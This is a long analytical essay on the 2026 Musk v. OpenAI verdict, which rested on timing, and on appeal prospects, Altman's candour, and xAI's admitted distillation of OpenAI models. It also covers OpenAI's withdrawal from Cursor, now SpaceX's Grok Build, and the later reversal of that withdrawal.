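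The jurors found unanimously that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were filed too late. Accounts of the Microsoft claim differ slightly. SFist, citing NBC News, wrote that the jury also rejected that claim as late, while Law360 reported that the jurors did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Both can be right, since the jury could find the claim late without deciding whether it was true. Either way, the claim against Microsoft could not succeed once the breach claim had failed.

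The jurors had to answer only the questions on timing, which may help explain why they deliberated for less than two hours after three weeks of evidence. The Decoder (2026) confirmed from the verdict form that they answered no other questions.

The jurors did not say when they thought Musk had learned of the breach. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), following The New York Times, reported a finding that he was aware of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021". But the form covered only the cut-off, so the jurors may have had 2019 or 2020 in mind. Or they may have believed he understood the situation only in 2022 but should have investigated sooner. The verdict therefore does not necessarily mean they found that Musk lied about his three phases of trust.

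The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. Judges traditionally decide charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims, and federal courts do not have to use a jury for them. Gonzalez Rogers had said before the deliberations that she would probably follow the jury on timing, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

The judge immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed all three claims orally, promising a short written ruling. Michigan Public quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". The decision was legally hers, and it addressed only whether the claims were filed in time.

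As a result, the judge could no longer remove Altman and Brockman or undo the for-profit company based on these claims, which removed a major risk for new investors. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to go public.

### How each side described the result

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

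The first remark is roughly accurate, although "technicality" understates the rule's importance. The defendants had spent years raising money, hiring people and signing contracts under a structure that Musk had known about since 2019, and a time limit protects them and the people they dealt with. His last remark is wrong. The jury could decide that he knew enough about an alleged breach by 2021 without deciding whether it had happened, and OpenAI did not have to admit wrongdoing to argue that he sued too late.

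The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". The jury was advisory and she made the decision, but if she had wanted to protect OpenAI, she could have tried to end the case in January. Instead she rejected OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests and sent it to trial, where Musk's lawyers questioned Altman and Brockman in public.

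Molo was more restrained than his client. He said he respected the jury, and he called its decision "technical" and pointed out that the decision had left the evidence about the charity unresolved.

Savitt said a competitor who had not got his way had brought the case. He was pleased with the verdict, though Local News Matters noted that it did not resolve whether his clients had been true to the mission. Microsoft welcomed the result and said it remained committed to its work with OpenAI.

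James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that the trial "ended on a calendar", not on whether Altman stole a charity. He thought it had hurt OpenAI anyway, because the worst documents about its governance were now permanently public. Those documents, such as Brockman's notes, matter more than the verdict for assessing Musk's accusation. Anyone can read them regardless of when Musk sued, and the time limit on his claims does not prevent the attorneys general from using them.

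### The appeal and the unfinished claims

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He repeated his warning about the damage to charitable giving. That explains why he wants to continue the case, but it is not a legal error that an appeals court could correct.

He also faced a procedural obstacle, because a losing party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over. The postponed antitrust claim and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved. Savitt said after the verdict that OpenAI was preparing to pursue the counterclaims, and that they accused Musk of abusing the legal process. Molo said he would ask the judge to let the appeal go ahead without waiting for the remaining claims.

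As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have published a decision. It is also unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers allowed an early appeal or what grounds Musk's lawyers have given in writing.

Any appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts defer heavily to trial courts on facts, and Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the date Musk's time ran out was a factual issue, according to Fortune. Shubha Ghosh, a Syracuse University law professor quoted in the College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, went further and said it was "a very rare circumstance that those can be appealed", because a time limit is usually a clear rule. Musk is free to appeal, so Ghosh presumably meant that such appeals rarely succeed. The rule was also less clear than usual here, because it depended on what Musk had reason to suspect.

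The advisory jury complicates any appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, although she thought a jury helped make the outcome legitimate. The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own decision, and federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own factual findings and legal conclusions. If her written ruling is too brief, the Ninth Circuit could ask her for a fuller one, which might not change the result.

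Musk would do better to argue that the judge applied the law wrongly. For example, he could say that people may relax their guard when someone who owes them a duty of loyalty reassures them, as he says Altman reassured him. California courts accept a version of that argument, but Musk would first have to show that Altman owed him such a duty. He could also call Microsoft's $10 billion investment a separate breach with its own three-year period for suing. The hard part would be explaining what the charity lost through that investment that OpenAI had not already moved in 2019.

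If the Ninth Circuit upholds the decision, these claims are over unless the Supreme Court takes the case, which is unlikely. If the Ninth Circuit reverses, it would most likely send the case back to Oakland rather than decide for itself whether anyone wronged the charity. Gonzalez Rogers would then face the question of whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, which she called a toss-up in March 2025.

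## Whether each side keeps its agreements

The jurors never had to decide whether they believed Altman, although Musk's lawyers had made his honesty central to their closing argument. Three months after the verdict, OpenAI said that Musk's companies break their contracts, and Musk called Altman and Brockman "utterly untrustworthy". The wording of the contracts and the companies' conduct could in principle settle OpenAI's accusation. Musk's accusation is about character, and the best witnesses are people who worked with the two men after he left in 2018. Musk is a poor witness for that period. When Savitt asked him at the trial about the nonprofit's recent initiatives, he answered, "I don't know what's going on at OpenAI," according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Musk Concludes Testimony At OpenAI Trial*.

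### What Altman's colleagues said about him

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had made it harder for them to do their job, but gave no examples. The accusation was serious because part-time directors learn most of what they know about a business from its chief executive, and the nonprofit could hardly control OpenAI if Altman told its board only part of the truth.

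Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. He pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had not expected its success. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily, for convenience, and that he had no financial interest in it. These are reasonable answers about ChatGPT and Altman's motive for holding the fund, but they do not explain why he didn't tell the board about it.

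Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, had written a 52-page memo for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. When Musk's lawyers questioned him in October 2025, before the trial, he confirmed that he had written it. But he said that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The memo is therefore strong evidence of what two senior colleagues thought of Altman, but weaker evidence that the individual incidents happened.

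After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal followed "a breakdown in trust" and did not arise from concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. They also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then gave him back his board seat.

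The review found that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman, but the summary contains no finding on whether he had been candid with them. OpenAI treated the review as the end of the matter and never published the full report. Altman apologised for one thing that March. He said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care".

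When Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman at the trial, they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, along with older criticism from his career as an executive and investor, Axios reported. One of the lawyers summarized the evidence by saying that Musk and other witnesses had testified that Altman was a liar, according to a Reuters report on Euronext's website. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that every important witness except Musk had supported Altman.

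Some of these witnesses have interests of their own. Toner lost her board seat because of the dispute, and Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. However, Sutskever wrote his memo while still at OpenAI, largely from what Murati had told him, and neither had a competing company to promote at the time. Both also supported Altman's return within days of his dismissal. They may have decided he was honest enough to lead OpenAI, or may only have wanted to stop the company from collapsing.

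Altman's record on specific commitments is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very capable AI. In May 2024, people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received that much. The team's two leaders had resigned by then.

That same month, reporters discovered that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and OpenAI dropped the terms. Vox then published company documents that contained the terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but his statement was at best incomplete. However, Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review found no commitment to California and Delaware that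 OpenAI had clearly broken.

Much less of this evidence concerns Brockman. When the board dismissed Altman, it also removed Brockman as chairman, but it did not accuse him of dishonesty and wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned in protest and returned with Altman. Sutskever confirmed that he had also written a critical memo about Brockman, which is not public. The best evidence against Brockman is his private note from 2017, in which he expected Musk to complain, correctly, that the co-founders had not been honest with him. In 2026 he also had to disclose financial ties to Altman that had not been public. The note and the financial ties are reason enough to question his candour on two subjects, but no former colleague is on record describing him the way some described Altman.

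The case against Altman is stronger. Several people who worked closely with him, and who had little reason to help Musk, concluded separately or together that they could not rely on what he told them. Their evidence does not justify calling him "utterly untrustworthy." Their complaints were mostly about what he told directors and executives in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence that he misled Musk in 2017 or took anything from the charity.

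### The Twitter contract

In its August notice, OpenAI gave no details of the Twitter contract it said Musk's company had broken, but it linked to an April 2023 New York Times article. The Times had reported that OpenAI was paying Twitter about $2 million a year to license its data, and that Musk ended the arrangement because he thought the price was too low. Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, also describes the contract as a data licensing deal that has ended.

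On 4 December 2022, Musk wrote that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's database for training and had put it "on pause for now". He had bought Twitter less than six weeks earlier, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT four days earlier. He said he needed to understand OpenAI's governance and revenue plans. He added that OpenAI had started as open source and nonprofit, and that "neither are still true".

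Musk therefore gave what had happened to OpenAI's nonprofit as a reason to stop supplying OpenAI, nearly four years before he raised it in response to OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor. In both cases a supplier cut off a customer it had come to distrust, but the legal difference may be large. OpenAI pointed to a clause that let it cancel after a change of owner, while nobody has shown whether Twitter's contract let Musk suspend or end the licence when he did.

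Without the contract's text, one cannot say whether Twitter broke it. If either side could end the licence at short notice, Twitter could have ended it without a breach, even if OpenAI had reason to complain. OpenAI does not appear to have sued, although $2 million a year may not have been worth a lawsuit.

Musk also had a commercial motive. In 2023 he threatened to sue over the use of Twitter's data to train AI, and other platforms were starting to charge for theirs. The investor Jason Calacanis predicted that Reddit would get $25–100 million from every AI developer that wanted its content, and Musk replied, "They're right," according to Fortune (2023). By that estimate, OpenAI was paying less than a tenth of the market price. But a company that agrees to a low price normally has to honour it until the contract ends, even if its owner changes.

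OpenAI added that Twitter had broken its contracts with "many others". Landlords and suppliers did sue Twitter over unpaid bills after Musk took over. These disputes are fair evidence that Musk is willing to test whether others will enforce a contract. But they concern payment, while OpenAI's worry about Cursor was that SpaceX would misuse its technology.

### What Musk admitted about distillation

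OpenAI's other example is closer to that worry. On 30 April 2026, Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own models on their outputs. Distillation can transfer some of a stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing it.

According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*, Musk first replied that AI companies generally do it. Savitt said this was a yes, and Musk answered, "Partly." Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way to develop its own, and Musk said, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." The New York Times recorded his first answer as "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," according to TechRound, but both accounts include "Partly."

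The word doesn't specify the extent of the distillation. Musk may have meant that a small share of Grok's training data came from OpenAI's models, or that xAI used them in only some stages of its work. His remark about validation suggests a milder practice, in which developers compare their model's answers with another model's to find mistakes. But he made that remark in reply to a broader question, after he gave a partial yes about training.

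In its notice, OpenAI wrote that Musk had admitted xAI "violated OpenAI's terms of service". He had admitted the conduct, at least in part, but the reported testimony does not show him admitting that it broke any terms. OpenAI drew that conclusion from its own rules, which bar customers from using its outputs to train competing models, as Particle.news' *Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models to Train Grok in Court* points out. OpenAI's standard terms have forbidden using outputs to "develop" such models, so they might also cover some kinds of validation.

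The conclusion is probably right if xAI obtained the outputs through an OpenAI account, because anyone who opens one accepts the terms. It is less certain if xAI collected ChatGPT outputs that other people had generated and put online. In December 2023, after Grok refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies, an xAI engineer said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had picked some up by accident. Musk did not mention accidents on the stand, and the phrase "standard practice" suggests that xAI collected the outputs deliberately.

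Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) confirms Musk's claim that distillation is common, but adds that the industry is becoming less accepting of it. American officials have accused Chinese developers of industrial espionage for distilling American models, and OpenAI complained about the Chinese company DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. A breach of contract is still a breach if competitors do the same, and according to OpenAI, xAI's own terms contain a similar rule. But if many AI companies distil one another's models, the admission is weaker evidence that xAI is less trustworthy than the rest, since few other heads of AI companies have had to answer the question under oath.

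Semafor also asked whether Musk feels entitled to distil OpenAI's models because he helped found the company and believes that others stole it. Musk has not made this argument, and it would be weak, because donating to a charity does not give the donor a right to use its products on better terms than everyone else. He would have a better argument if OpenAI had been required to publish its models for anyone to use, but its founding documents do not go that far.

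### Distrust or competition

The Twitter contract and the distillation testimony gave OpenAI some reason to be careful with SpaceX. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave Cursor that it did not mention, since it sells a competing coding tool, Codex.

*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, gives the commercial explanation for the withdrawal. A coding tool consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model access to files, plans its work and runs the code it writes. Cursor offered one of the best harnesses for OpenAI's models. Without it, programmers who wanted the strongest OpenAI models in a harness designed for those models would have more reason to choose OpenAI's Codex. IDC argues that this advantage helps explain why OpenAI was willing to lose the revenue from Cursor, which had become one of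 the largest buyers of other companies' models, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

OpenAI would have benefited in this way whatever its motive. It had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including while it was selling Codex, so competition between the two tools had not been enough to make it leave. The sale to SpaceX gave Cursor an owner that OpenAI both distrusted and competed with in developing models.

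Cursor had also begun to help that competitor before the sale closed. In July it released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Whenever a programmer used an OpenAI model in Cursor to write, review or debug code, the output could be used to train another model. IDC notes that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing those outputs. Still, a company that owned both Cursor and Grok would have had plenty of excellent training data and a strong temptation to use it.

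The two explanations, distrust and competition, are hard to separate because training Grok on OpenAI's outputs would both break OpenAI's terms and strengthen a competitor. OpenAI could sincerely distrust SpaceX and still care about this breach mainly because the two companies compete.

The timing does not favour either explanation. OpenAI's right to cancel would soon have lapsed, so the company would have acted at about the same time for either reason.

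OpenAI's treatment of individual programmers is more informative. After the shutoff, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, codes that charge usage to their OpenAI accounts. If OpenAI had wanted above all to drive programmers to Codex, it might have tried to close off this option. The keys also fit OpenAI's stated concern, because each programmer would have had a direct contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI could have traced suspicious use to an account and blocked it. But the protection would have been incomplete, because the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. The keys would also have been less convenient than Cursor's built-in service, so some programmers might have moved to Codex anyway.

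Many start-ups build on OpenAI's models assuming they are "neutral infrastructure", as Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put it, and his complaint has some merit in their case. However, Cursor had signed a contract that let OpenAI withdraw after a change of owner, so it had accepted in writing that the supply was not entirely neutral.

The programmers who relied on Cursor had not agreed to that clause and could not read it. The law gave them little protection. The Next Web pointed out that European rules protect customers who want to leave a cloud provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them, and that no one has ruled on whether the rules cover AI models.

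Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, but it had earlier restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Anthropic did not need to cite a broken contract, because the prospect of a competitor owning Windsurf was reason enough. IDC infers that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it values access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, AI companies decide whom to supply largely by their commercial interests, and OpenAI might well have wanted to leave Cursor even if Musk's companies had kept all their agreements.

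The most plausible explanation is that competition made OpenAI want to protect its outputs, and Musk's record made it doubt that a contract would protect them. OpenAI publicly gave only the second reason, which was the more flattering one.

### How OpenAI and SpaceX came to terms

When the 12 November cutoff arrived, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced no new end date and that its models were still available at the start of December.

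By then SpaceX had dropped the Cursor name. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the editor was now called Grok Build but kept the harness that had made it popular. SpaceX put the editor and its own command-line tool under a single brand, and the command-line tool now runs on Cursor's harness too. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, published on DevOps.com, called the change much more than a new name because SpaceX had also rebuilt how the product's AI agents work. The new name tied the product more closely to OpenAI's competitor, but SpaceX still offered other companies' models in it.

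On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. OpenAI would keep its models in Grok Build and make Astra available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Minutes earlier, SpaceX had announced that Grok Build now carried the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had withheld in August. *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

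The agreement weakens the theory that OpenAI left mainly to help Codex. Codex still competed with Grok Build in December, and the new name made the rivalry more obvious, yet OpenAI supplied its best models again. OpenAI also said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Those protections guard against distillation, which suggests that the concern was real in August.

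On a more sceptical reading, OpenAI gave notice partly to get a better contract. It had called the November date "proposed", and its right to cancel briefly gave it a strong bargaining position. OpenAI could also have really distrusted its customer, which would have been a good reason to seek stricter terms.

Musk wrote that he couldn't care less about losing OpenAI's models, but his company SpaceX then spent three months negotiating to keep them. IDC wrote in September that his remark understated the importance of OpenAI's decision.

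OpenAI had just signed another contract with one of Musk's companies, SpaceX, but did not withdraw its accusation that his companies break contracts. It said "important technical progress" by the two companies had made the agreement possible. If that progress lets OpenAI detect or prevent misuse of its outputs by itself, it can rely less on SpaceX's word. Neither company has published how the protections work.
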